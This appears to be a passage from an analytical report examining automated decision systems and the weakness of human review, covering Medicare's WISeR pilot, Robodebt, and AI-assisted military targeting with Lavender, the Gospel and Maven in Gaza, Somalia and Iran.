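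*AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) explains that WISeR contractors earn money from requests that do not lead to a paid claim. When a contractor rejects a bill after treatment, CMS calculates the contractor's payment by taking what Medicare would have paid and applying several percentages, one of which depends on the contractor's accuracy and speed. US law forbids enforcement quotas at the federal tax agency, but a WISeR contractor's income rises directly with the value of what it refuses.

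If the percentages work out at 10%, the company earns $500 for refusing a $5,000 procedure and nothing for approving it. CMS takes the payment back if the patient wins an appeal, but if the chance of that is one in twenty, a refusal still earns $475 on average. Losing the $500 only leaves the company where it would have been if it had approved the procedure, so this safeguard cannot by itself make a doubtful refusal unprofitable. Penalties and the adjustment for accuracy could, if CMS detects enough of the bad refusals.

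As further safeguards, the pilot requires a human clinician to review every denial and lets doctors resubmit a request or discuss it with the contractor's clinicians, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model*. Early figures from Texas suggest that human review changed many decisions there. About 62% of requests were approved at first and 84% after a physician's review, according to newspaper reporting cited in Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. Physicians therefore approved more than half of the requests that were not approved at first. Those patients still had to wait, and the figures don't show whether the remaining refusals were right.

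Treatment can be delayed even when a request is not denied. Between January and March, CMS wrote to four of the six contractors about backlogs, missing paperwork and questionable patterns of denials, Hanson reports. The letters became public because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for them. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes an earlier batch of about 1,000 pages as evidence of widespread delays and reports of patient harm. The group opposes the way the programme works, but *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) includes similar accounts from doctors and patients. Officials replied that prior authorization can reduce fraud and contain costs. In a June letter released by the Office of Representative DelBene (2026), lawmakers asked CMS how many requests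 the companies had approved, refused or dismissed, and how long they took. A dismissed request can also hold up treatment, but the rule about clinicians covers denials.

Unlike the other cases, WISeR has been studied with a comparison group. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the pilot states with other states over the first six months. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) reports that epidural steroid injections fell by about 15% and other targeted services by about 20%. Services outside the pilot did not change significantly, so a general drop in medical care is an unlikely explanation. The data included patients outside Medicare, whom the pilot did not cover, so the fall among Medicare patients may have been larger.

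The pilot aimed to reduce the use of procedures, and for low-value procedures a reduction may be a good result. But the study counted procedures, so it does not show how many patients avoided a useless injection and how many gave up on a useful one. It also does not isolate the effect of the AI, because doctors might have asked for fewer procedures even if clerks had handled the same forms.

### Simple rules did much of the damage

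Of these systems, only nH Predict and some of the WISeR companies' tools make the kind of statistical judgement that people usually mean by AI, and the evidence of error is weakest for those two. Robodebt used division to calculate debts, PxDx looks up pairs of codes in a list, and MiDAS also seems to have applied fixed rules to wage and benefit records.

Software therefore did not need machine learning to produce bad decisions in large numbers. In Australia and Michigan, it let agencies issue adverse decisions at almost no cost, and the agencies treated a person's failure to reply as consent or guilt. An official with a calculator could have worked out the student's false debt in a minute, but the department could not have paid officials to do that 20,000 times a week. At least some of those officials would probably also have noticed that the student had no job while receiving the benefit.

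A simple rule should also be easier to challenge, because anyone who sees it can test it. But Robodebt went ahead even though lawyers had already identified the flaw in averaging, so a more transparent model would not have been enough to stop it either. AI may let insurers automate more kinds of decisions. Fixed rules cannot read a doctor's notes or judge whether a patient can climb stairs, so insurers have had to leave many such decisions to people. A model that writes plausible reasons for a refusal could let insurers make these decisions in bulk at low cost, and its mistakes would be harder to see than a wrong average.

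The cases also differ in how well they illustrate throughput pressure. PxDx is the clearest example, with a person nominally vetting far more candidates than anyone could check. In Robodebt, the problem arose earlier, when planners chose a number of cases too large to vet. In WISeR, the payment rule could encourage refusals even if very few requests arrived.

### The systems that nobody investigates

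Because inquiries follow scandals, they cannot show whether the features they criticise are any less common in systems that work.

Suppose 100 agencies automate their debt collection, five of them cause a scandal, and inquiries find that all five had a savings target. If only ten of the 100 had such a target, half of those ten caused a scandal, and targets look dangerous. If 90 had one, about 6% of them caused a scandal, barely above the 5% for all the agencies. The five inquiry reports would read the same in both situations.

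Some failures also escape notice. Robodebt sent out so many letters that it drew wide newspaper coverage within four months, but an agency that raised 50 false debts a week in the same way might never attract a journalist's attention. The record therefore leaves out unnoticed failures as well as successes, and counting scandals could make automation look either more or less dangerous than it is. The Ombudsman's 2017 report also shows that officials can mislead an inquiry that depends on them for documents.

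Comparisons within a case avoid part of the problem. The manual system before Robodebt used the same kinds of records and the same discrepancies, but an officer had to confirm each debt. The loss of that check is therefore a more convincing cause of Robodebt's errors than data-matching itself, although the officers also worked on stronger cases. Michigan's review covered tens of thousands of decisions, including many that nobody had complained about, so it gives a much more reliable estimate of the error rate than complaints or appeals could.

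Comparing systems would require examining them before they cause a scandal. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Australia consider giving a body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. The Australian Government accepted all 56 of the commission's recommendations, some only in principle. If such a body audited randomly chosen systems, it would also find out how many agencies set a savings target and still raised correct debts.

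## Testimony and reporting: Israel's target lists in Gaza

The evidence about how Israel's military chose its targets in Gaza is weaker than the Royal Commission's evidence on Robodebt, because it comes mostly from intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to journalists and from the military's own statements. The officers' accounts conflict with the military's over how much checking took place.

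The war began after 7 October 2023, when militants led by Hamas, which governed Gaza, killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted about 240. Much of the testimony appeared in +972 Magazine, an Israeli publication fiercely critical of Israel's conduct of the war, and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. The magazine's November 2023 article *‘A mass assassination factory’* draws on testimony from seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), published the following April, reports interviews with six intelligence officers who had served in the war and used AI to generate targets.

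### The Gospel and Lavender

The Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) combines data from many sources and recommends buildings and other physical objects as targets to a human analyst. *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (Brumfiel, 2023) reports that an early version was trained on plenty of examples of targets but lacked examples of non-targets, because Israeli analysts had not kept data on the targets they rejected. The American group that documented this flaw after a short war in 2021 hoped that the military had since fixed it.

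Abraham's sources said that Lavender analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Islamic Jihad, another militant group. It learned which features known members had in common and looked for those features in everyone else. Officers chose the rating above which a person became a potential target.

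A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence branch, describes a similar machine. Its examples of suspicious features include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses. Civilians who flee bombing also change phones and addresses, so those changes probably became less informative once the war began. The commander complained of a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets and hoped AI would remove it, although a person would still decide whether to attack.

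### From 50 targets a year to 100 a day

Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that the military had at times created only 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that its new AI-based targeting unit had generated 100 a day during the 2021 war. That would be about 730 times the old rate. Tal Mimran, a lecturer who has worked for the Israeli government on targeting, told Brumfiel that 20 officers might produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, while the Gospel and related systems could suggest about 200 in 10 to 12 days, or roughly 18 a day. Kochavi's figure may include the work of the hundreds of officers and soldiers in the unit.

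The military's public figures show how many targets it struck. The daily rates in the table follow from totals that +972 Magazine collected.

| War | Targets struck | Days | Targets a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266–6,231 | 51 | 103–122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 2023, first 35 days | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

Officers who had served in the earlier wars said that the air force ran out of targets with military value after three weeks in 2014 and after ten days in 2021. Early in 2023, a senior official said that the military could, for the first time, generate targets faster than it attacked them. The 9th Division in Vietnam never had such a surplus. In the war later that year, the air force struck targets about three times as fast as in 2021 and kept going, but it is unclear how many of the 15,000 targets came from the Gospel.

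### What 90% accuracy means

About two weeks into the war, Abraham's sources said, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found that it had correctly identified an affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence behind each name.

The list reportedly held 37,000 names at its peak. If 10% were wrong, 3,700 people did not belong on it. With a sample of 300, the margin of error would be about 3.4 percentage points, so the number of wrong names could have been between about 2,400 and 5,000. These figures count names, not deaths, because the sources did not say how many of the people on the list the military attacked.

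Wrong names were much rarer on Israel's list than false accusations were in Michigan's unemployment system. About 1.6 in every 1,000 Gazans who were not members would have been listed by mistake. Across Gaza's population, that rate would still produce thousands of errors, and each one could lead to the bombing of a family's home.

The 90% figure also applied only to the threshold in use when the staff drew their sample. Suppose the list then held 20,000 names, 2,000 of them wrong, and officers later lowered the threshold until it reached 37,000. If only 60% of the 17,000 added names were right, the longer list would contain 8,800 wrong names, or 24%. The officers could still believe the list was 90% accurate.

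The definition of a member matters too, because people can be affiliated with Hamas without fighting for it. Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza, according to +972 Magazine, which is fewer than the 33,300 names that would be correct at 90% precision. Members of Islamic Jihad may explain the difference, but so could a loose definition of membership or a precision well below 90%.

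The check could not show how many members Lavender missed, because the staff sampled only people it had flagged. The 33,300 correct names would be 83% of Gaza's militants if there were 40,000, and 56% if there were 60,000. The sample would give the same 90% in either case. To estimate the misses, the staff would also have had to check people with low ratings.

### A 20-second check

B., a senior officer, told Abraham that he spent about 20 seconds on each name. He checked only that the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women and a woman's name suggested an error. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Officers still had to consider how many civilians a strike might kill.

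Checking 37,000 names would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, or 18,500 hours at half an hour each. Twelve reviewers, each working six hours a day, would finish in three days at the faster speed and 257 days at the slower one.

Checking that a voice was male could catch women whom Lavender had flagged, but not civilian men. B. said that a common mistake arose when a Hamas member gave his phone to his son, his brother or some other man. Any of these men would pass the check, even if someone listened for longer.

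Lack of time may not fully explain such a short check. B. said he did dozens a day, and 60 checks of 20 seconds take only 20 minutes, although he may have had many other duties. He also said that officers checked more carefully at first and stopped when they saw that Lavender was usually right. This fits Yin and colleagues' argument that a reviewer has little reason to keep looking when errors are rare.

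Some of the officers defended the practice. One argued that it was not worth an analyst's time to verify a junior militant during a war. B. trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. That comparison is fair if the alternative to Lavender was a grieving soldier's judgement, but the army could also have kept the software and had analysts check the evidence.

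### Demands for more targets

Some of the testimony directly describes throughput pressure. A member of the military's targeting unit told +972 Magazine that there was no time to examine a target in depth and that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". B. recalled superiors shouting, "Bring us more targets." On days when too few people had a high enough rating, he said, officers attacked people with lower ratings.

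Officers could also get more targets by broadening the definition of a Hamas operative. B. said the army sometimes did this, and that Lavender then flagged police officers and civil defence workers. Another source, who had worked with the team that trained the system, said its training data already included civil defence workers. A program trained on these workers' communications is more likely to flag other civilians who communicate in similar ways.

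One officer said he added about 1,200 people, on his own initiative, to a system that tracked targets and alerted officers when a target came home. He did it because the number of attacks had fallen, and he did not mention any new evidence about the people he added. He said it "made sense" to him at the time, but in retrospect it seemed a serious decision for someone of his rank to make.

Limits on civilian deaths affected how many of these targets officers could bomb. Two sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, having previously authorised none. It authorised more than 100 for some senior commanders. According to B., the limit for junior militants fell to five after a week, which made attacks much harder because officers could not bomb a house when the whole family was home. The army later raised the limit again. If B.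 is right, a strict limit restrained officers despite their long list of targets.

A surplus of targets can also make restraint easier. C., another officer, said nobody minded if a strike did not go ahead, because another 36,000 people were waiting. But the army could benefit from this only by becoming more selective, and the officers described pressure to be less selective.

### Separating the software from the orders

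Some of the destruction resulted from decisions that commanders made before anyone consulted a score. The sources said that in earlier wars the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and only after lengthy checks of the evidence. After 7 October, it made every member of Hamas's armed wing a target. This order required a list of tens of thousands of people, which analysts could not have compiled by hand.

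Lavender also cannot explain the scale of the first strikes, because they came before the army reportedly approved the automatic use of the system's lists. The military said it hit 2,687 targets in the first five days, including 1,329 "power targets", a category that includes high-rises and public buildings. Officers who had worked on such strikes in earlier wars said the aim was to put pressure on civilians.

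In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) repeats an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. Herzi Halevi, the head of the military, reported that 1,500 targets had been struck, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. Halevi answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. Netanyahu replied that he did not care about targets and told him to bring down buildings. If the account is accurate, the need for approved targets was limiting the bombing, and Netanyahu wanted to remove that limit.

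A hypothetical example shows that a policy of bombing targets at home could cause most of the harm even when the software makes mistakes. One officer, A., imagined a house containing one Hamas member and ten civilians. If the army bombed 1,000 such houses, killing everyone inside, and 10% of its targets were not Hamas members, it would kill 900 militants and 10,100 other people. With flawless software, it would leave 100 of the houses alone, and the number of other people killed would fall by 11%, to 9,000. Nearly all of those 9,000 would survive if the army attacked the same 900 militants away from their families.

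The software may have mattered more because it increased the number of houses targeted than because it chose some wrongly. Ben Daniel argues that the government wanted destruction on a scale that existing procedures could not sustain, and that AI made it possible. This is plausible for attacks on junior militants, whom Israel had not routinely tracked before the war. But without the software, the army might have bombed less, or it might have bombed buildings on even less evidence, as Netanyahu reportedly urged.

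### The military's reply

Israel's military, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), denies the central allegations. In a statement to the Guardian, which appears in the AI Incident Database's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the IDF called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence about militants. It said Lavender was not a list of people eligible for attack, and that the military used no AI system to identify terrorists or predict who was one. It also said most of its munitions were precision-guided, and rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

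A longer account by the IDF (2024), updated in October 2026, describes how the process is supposed to work. The Gospel suggests objects that deserve an analyst's attention, and Lavender organises existing intelligence about people. A trained analyst must independently examine the basis of any suggestion and decide whether the object or person meets the legal definition of a target. An authorised intelligence officer must then approve the analyst's conclusion. Neither tool can be the sole basis for identifying a target, however accurate it is.

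An operational commander decides whether to strike an identified target, after considering legal, humanitarian and operational advice. For each strike, the commander must weigh the expected military advantage against the expected harm to civilians, and the rules do not allow strikes on a whole category of targets without assessing each one. The IDF argue that the tools make analysts better informed and reduce errors, and call the claim that AI selects targets autonomously "completely false".

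The rules are relevant evidence, and officers who broke them may have wanted to blame a machine. But the statement includes no review times or rejection rates, so it does not show how often analysts followed the rules. Earlier public remarks also seem to conflict with parts of the denial. In November 2023, the military said that the Gospel used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace". Abraham obtained a recording of a lecture given earlier that year, in which the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a system that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants and ranked them against a threshold. The lecturer may not have been describing Lavender, but a system that ranks people in this way does try to predict who is a militant.

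### Can both accounts be true?

In *Expedient or Reckless?*, the war crimes researcher Elliott thinks that the military's and the officers' accounts can mostly both be true. Elliott suggests that the military is describing how it designed the tools and the process, while the officers are describing what happened under the pressure of an unexpected war. Tools meant to give analysts a starting point became a way to validate targets. Mimran's comments support both parts of this view. Mimran has said that lawyers and commanders sometimes reject the machine's proposals, but also told Brumfiel that analysts under pressure are more likely to accept them.

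Elliott tests the military's version with arithmetic. The air force announced strikes on 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. Mimran estimates that the responsible command had at most 50 lawyers, and from this Elliott guesses that about ten were on duty for targeting at any time. Each would have had about 17 minutes per target, or about 27 minutes using the military's other figure of 2,687 targets in five days. Both are short for a decision that may kill a family, but far longer than 20 seconds. Analysts had also probably checked some of the targets before the war.

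Cox, a former military lawyer, objected in a comment on the article that a lawyer does not have to review every strike. Cox argued that well-trained commanders can apply the law themselves, and that a large war may involve too many targets for lawyers to review them all. Cox also warned against assuming that unnamed sources are accurate, and suggested instead that the IDF used technology to choose targets better and reduce the risk to civilians. The objection about legal review weakens the argument about lawyers, but someone still had to check the intelligence.

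Noah Sylvia of RUSI, a British defence think tank, is also cautious in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*. Sylvia writes that outsiders cannot fully assess the claims without access to the IDF's systems, but that the number of strikes makes thorough analysis of every target less likely. Sylvia attributes the reported haste to automation bias, fatigue and pressure to approve many targets, and concludes that the military used AI to speed up targeting rather than refine it. Sylvia still blames human choices alone for any failure to protect civilians.

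Elliott's explanation leaves one disagreement unresolved. The officers said that the army had authorised them to use Lavender's lists without examining the evidence, not that they had ignored the rules when they were busy. The IDF say that their rules forbid using the lists this way. Either the officers misunderstood or misdescribed their instructions, or someone with authority gave an order that contradicted the written rules.

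### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Later evidence has clarified the scale of the destruction more than how officers approved strikes. Ben Daniel cites a United Nations satellite analysis that found damage to about 193,000 buildings by July 2025, or 78% of all structures in Gaza. In January 2026, Israeli military officials reportedly accepted a death toll of around 70,000, after the military had routinely disputed figures from Gaza's health ministry. Neither figure shows how many people died in strikes that began with the Gospel or Lavender.

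The number of witnesses has grown with *NAZA*, a documentary that the Guardian produced, named after the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. It uses earlier investigative reporting and testimony from 24 anonymous members of Israel's military and intelligence services, according to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026). The directors, Abraham and Szor (2026), say in *‘NAZA’* that the film shows the killing of civilians was calculated and intentional. Abraham also wrote the Lavender investigation, so the film is not a fully independent check on it, and the two may share some witnesses.

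The military disputed the film's allegations in December, when the film became free to watch (i24NEWS, *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA as it becomes available to watch*, 2026). Zlochin argues that the directors misrepresent a system designed to limit casualties, and questions whether the witnesses had first-hand knowledge of the decisions they describe (*NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, 2026). An analyst who spends 20 seconds on a name may not know what a commander checks later, but two of the officers in Abraham's 2024 investigation said they had served in target operation rooms, which are closer to the decision to strike.

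In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis that found that Lavender violated international humanitarian law. If officers had to check only that a target was male, that is a serious legal problem, but a legal argument cannot establish that this was all they had to check.

### How far the testimony can be trusted

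Some of the best-known claims have more support than others. The table shows which of the officers Abraham interviewed made each claim and what the military said about the same subject.

| Claim | Source | Military's position |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender marked about 37,000 people | Four officers | No such list of people to attack exists |
| Reviews took about 20 seconds | One senior officer | An analyst must examine every target independently |
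| The army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths per junior militant | Two officers, who gave different figures | Commanders assess every strike individually |
| Officers lowered the threshold when targets ran short | One senior officer | No AI system predicts who is a terrorist |

The officers were describing their own work, and some admitted to conduct that could expose them to prosecution. B., for example, said he helped to kill thousands of people. Few people would invent such admissions to improve their reputation, so they are good evidence that the procedures existed at least where these officers served. They are much weaker evidence of how common the procedures were, because officers troubled by what they had done may have been more willing to talk, and officers in other units may have seen careful checks.

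The witnesses also disagree about when the mass bombing happened. E., another of Abraham's sources, said that large-scale strikes on junior militants lasted only a week or two and then stopped, mainly to save bombs. Others said that the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war and began tracking everyone on them a few weeks later. If E. is right, the period in which a 20-second check could lead to a strike may have been very short.

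Other journalists' reporting offers some corroboration. According to The Jerusalem Post, The Washington Post found in December 2024 that senior officers had argued about whether AI recommendations received enough scrutiny. This suggests that not every recommendation had clearly been examined thoroughly. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools the military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, though this concerns the quality of the proposals more than the quality of the checks.

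Testimony cannot establish an error rate or how many people would have lived if officers had spent half an hour on each name, but internal records might. The results of the sample check would show what the staff counted as an affiliation with Hamas, and a history of the thresholds would show whether officers lowered them on days when they were short of targets. If the software recorded when officers opened and approved each name, investigators could compare those times with B.'s account of 20 seconds per name.

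## Strike records and investigations: the Maven system in Somalia and Iran

The evidence on Maven, the US military's main AI targeting system, includes more than officers' testimony. Monitors have counted strikes and civilian deaths in Somalia, and the White House has published the total number of targets struck in Iran. But the military seldom discloses which strikes used AI, and little is public about how long anyone spent on each target.

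### From sensor data to strike plan

Maven began in 2017 as a US defence department project that used computer vision to pick out objects such as vehicles in drone footage. Google helped at first but left in 2018 after protests, and the software company Palantir took over. The project became the Maven Smart System, which now covers most of the work between spotting a target and attacking it.

Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, sets out the steps. Maven collects radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data, and combines them into one picture of the battlefield. Officers previously had to consult eight or nine separate systems. In late 2024 the military added Claude, a language model from Anthropic, so that commanders could ask for a list of, say, radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by strategic importance. (The Pentagon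 has since barred Anthropic, which refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and has recruited other companies, including OpenAI.)

After a commander picks a target, Maven identifies the unit best placed to strike it and suggests a direction of attack and a weapon. The commander selects a plan by clicking on the screen. Once the attack is over, the system can process the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

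People have to decide whether something is a legitimate target and whether to strike it. For a fixed site such as a naval base, the first decision may come years before a war. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the usual procedure for Iran. Analysts add the site to a list built up over decades by the military and maintained by Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East. Military lawyers scrutinise the list. Reviewers check the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and if they notice anything odd, they can ask for a computer comparison of old and new satellite images.

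Albergotti's sources said the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, not fixed sites already on a list. Maven may therefore speed up the planning of a strike on a fixed site without having proposed the target.

### What the saved time could be used for

According to Albergotti, Maven cuts planning time from hours or days to minutes. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said in March 2026 that AI tools sift data in seconds so that leaders can "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Klare reports that officials also value the speed because it gives Iran no time to rebuild what it has lost. Palantir says its technology is critical to protecting civilians in wartime.

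The argument that speed helps judgement is reasonable. Suppose an officer spends 50 minutes assembling each target's file and ten minutes checking it. If software cuts the assembly to ten minutes, the officer can spend 50 minutes on the check and still finish as many targets as before. The software could also improve the check, since it can compare far more images than a person.

But the same officer could keep the ten-minute check and process three times as many targets. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says militaries deploy such systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, adds that militaries rarely ask for features that would prevent such harm, and so don't get them. Both opinions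 are informed, but neither man gave figures on how officers use the time saved.

### Somalia before and after Maven

In December 2017 the US military brought Maven to Baledogle, an air base in Somalia, where American special forces were fighting the insurgent group al-Shabaab. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars and the news site The Intercept, compares the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the numbers. The last row of the table is calculated from the first two.

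| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the additional deaths came from the greater number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than in the earlier period. The other 19 deaths came from the higher toll per strike.

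The evidence for a rise in volume is therefore much stronger than for any loss of precision. The rates being compared are one in seven of the earlier strikes (about nine) and one in five of the later ones (about 31). Even if the risk per strike had not changed, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in four.

The counts also seem to include some weakly supported reports. The minimum for the four years is 104 deaths, but Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives a minimum of 91 for the whole campaign since 2007, counting only deaths that US forces have confirmed or for which it grades the reporting as fair. The US military has confirmed only five civilian deaths in Somalia. Weaker reports could bias the comparison if they are more common in the later period, which may be the case because journalists and local groups could have paid more attention as the bombing intensified.

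The most serious problem is that the rules for strikes changed at about the same time. The Intercept (2019) reported that President Donald Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities" in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived. Until then, a strike had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. According to Bot Mutiny, the administration loosened this standard, let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and used private contractors more. Each of these changes could have produced more strikes and more civilian deaths without any AI.

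The increase had also started before Maven could have had much effect. Figures republished by Airwars show that US strikes in Yemen and Somalia more than tripled in Trump's first year in office, and nearly all of that year preceded Maven's arrival. The number later fell while the technology improved. President Joe Biden launched 51 strikes in Somalia in four years, fewer than the 63 Trump launched in 2019 alone, according to Common Dreams. In Trump's second term, the military had carried out at least 104 in 2026 by the end of November. The number of strikes in Somalia has followed the president's policy much more closely than the state of the software.

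Maven could still have made a loose policy easier to carry out, because officers who are allowed to strike more people need to find more targets, and finding them was one of Maven's purposes. A fairer test would compare the months between the change of rules and Maven's arrival with the months that followed, though nine months of strikes may be too few for a clear answer. It would be better still to compare strikes that used Maven with strikes under the same rules that did not, but the Pentagon has not published the list of strikes that used it. Shabibi concludes cautiously that the data contain no evidence for the claim by Maven's advocates that it reduces harm, but do not prove that it caused any.

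Even this kind of comparison is becoming harder to make. US Africa Command stopped sharing its casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026).

Shabibi also describes a strike in Syria in which Maven's role is known. In October 2019, American special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Barakat, a survivor, said he and two friends were on their way home from work at an olive press. The friends died, and Barakat lost an arm. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

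The early models often failed to detect objects in unfamiliar terrain, according to *Project Maven*, a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. But at Barisha the system correctly detected a vehicle. Computer vision could not establish who was inside, even with a more accurate detector, and the commander had to decide in the middle of a raid.

### 13,000 targets in 38 days

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. O'Connor reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. According to the White House's 8 April count, cited by Klare, the US military struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, including over 2,000 command posts and related sites, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 targets in Iran's industrial base.

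That is an average of about 340 targets a day, below the 429 a day that Israel reported for the first 35 days in Gaza. The first day's total was about three times the daily average for the rest of the period, although it may include Israeli strikes.

These numbers alone don't show that proper checks were impossible. If a reviewer needed half an hour per target and worked six hours a day, 29 reviewers could have kept up with the average. At the same rate, 42 reviewers could have checked the first day's list in the two days before the war. The United States has thousands of people who gather intelligence and build target lists, so it could have assigned that many.

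Updating the underlying intelligence is a much bigger job. From 2017, when war with North Korea seemed possible, American agencies set out to update several thousand outdated targets there with new satellite images and other intelligence. The most important updates took more than a year, according to InoSMI's *Обо всем знали* (2026), a Russian translation of an article by Manson. Reviewers could have rechecked every file on Iran before the war, but updating them all would therefore have taken more than a few weeks.

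Like the body count in Vietnam, the White House's total is an output metric. It counts targets struck, whether or not the strikes weakened Iran. In July, Cooper reportedly told the White House that the list of targets had been "mostly exhausted", but in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers still using the Strait of Hormuz. Feldstein blames an excessive focus on the number of targets struck and says leaders confused speed and scale with victory. The war's outcome might have been just as disappointing if every target had been correct, so it is not evidence of poor checking.

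### The strike on the school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, stood next to a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The school's building had once been part of the base. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an analysis of satellite images in which a wall separating the two appears sometime between 2013 and 2016.

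The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* describes the morning of 28 February, a school day. Bombs began to fall on Tehran at around 9:40, and school staff in Minab started phoning parents to ask them to collect their children. One father came for his ten-year-old son and offered a lift to two younger relatives, who told him their own father was on the way. About ten minutes after leaving, he heard the explosions. The strike hit at least five buildings in the compound, and the school collapsed.

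Airwars later identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and thinks the full toll could be as high as 168. The local prosecutor counted 156 dead, 120 of them pupils, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

Trump at first blamed Iran, although the missiles were Tomahawks, which Iran is not known to possess. By 11 March, officials had told reporters of a preliminary finding that an American "targeting error" was responsible (Turse, 2026, *Pentagon Report*). Central Command had fired at coordinates from a database run by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service. The database still listed the school as part of the base.

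In 2019, an American intelligence analyst studying possible targets in Iran noticed that a school now occupied part of the site. The analyst recorded this in a system with no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Manson's sources said that others checked the site repeatedly in the following years but did not correct the database entry.

The fault was long-standing. The official database dates from the 1980s and depends on people entering changes by hand. Analysts record what they see in images in at least two systems that have never been connected to it. A former senior official told Manson that in the mid-2010s some entries for low-priority places such as Syria were 10 to 20 years out of date. The Pentagon's planned replacement, which uses machine learning, is years late.

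### The unpublished inquiry

After the strike, Cooper ordered an investigation and appointed an air force general from outside Central Command to lead it. The general submitted a report in April, and Central Command kept it. In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) described the pressure from Congress to publish it. In October, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon would hold the report until after the 3 November elections. According to Crust News's summary, the report was nearly finished and blamed flawed intelligence, out-of-date images and too much reliance on AI. On 26 November, O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released it. In 2021, by comparison, the Pentagon took less than a month to explain and accept responsibility for a missile strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul.

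By early July, the military had also not ordered the third stage of its standard damage assessment for the strike, according to Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*. In this stage, DIA analysts normally review all the relevant images and intelligence. The first two stages took a week and indicated that the United States had hit the school.

One of Cohen's sources said that senior leaders wanted to avoid another embarrassment. A year earlier, a third-stage review had contradicted Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme, and the agency's director later lost his job. A US official said instead that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage. But a third-stage review in March could have warned commanders about similar entries in the database while they were still striking hundreds of targets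 a day. Interviews with those involved might have given the same warning, but Cohen's sources said that Central Command also restricted access to them.

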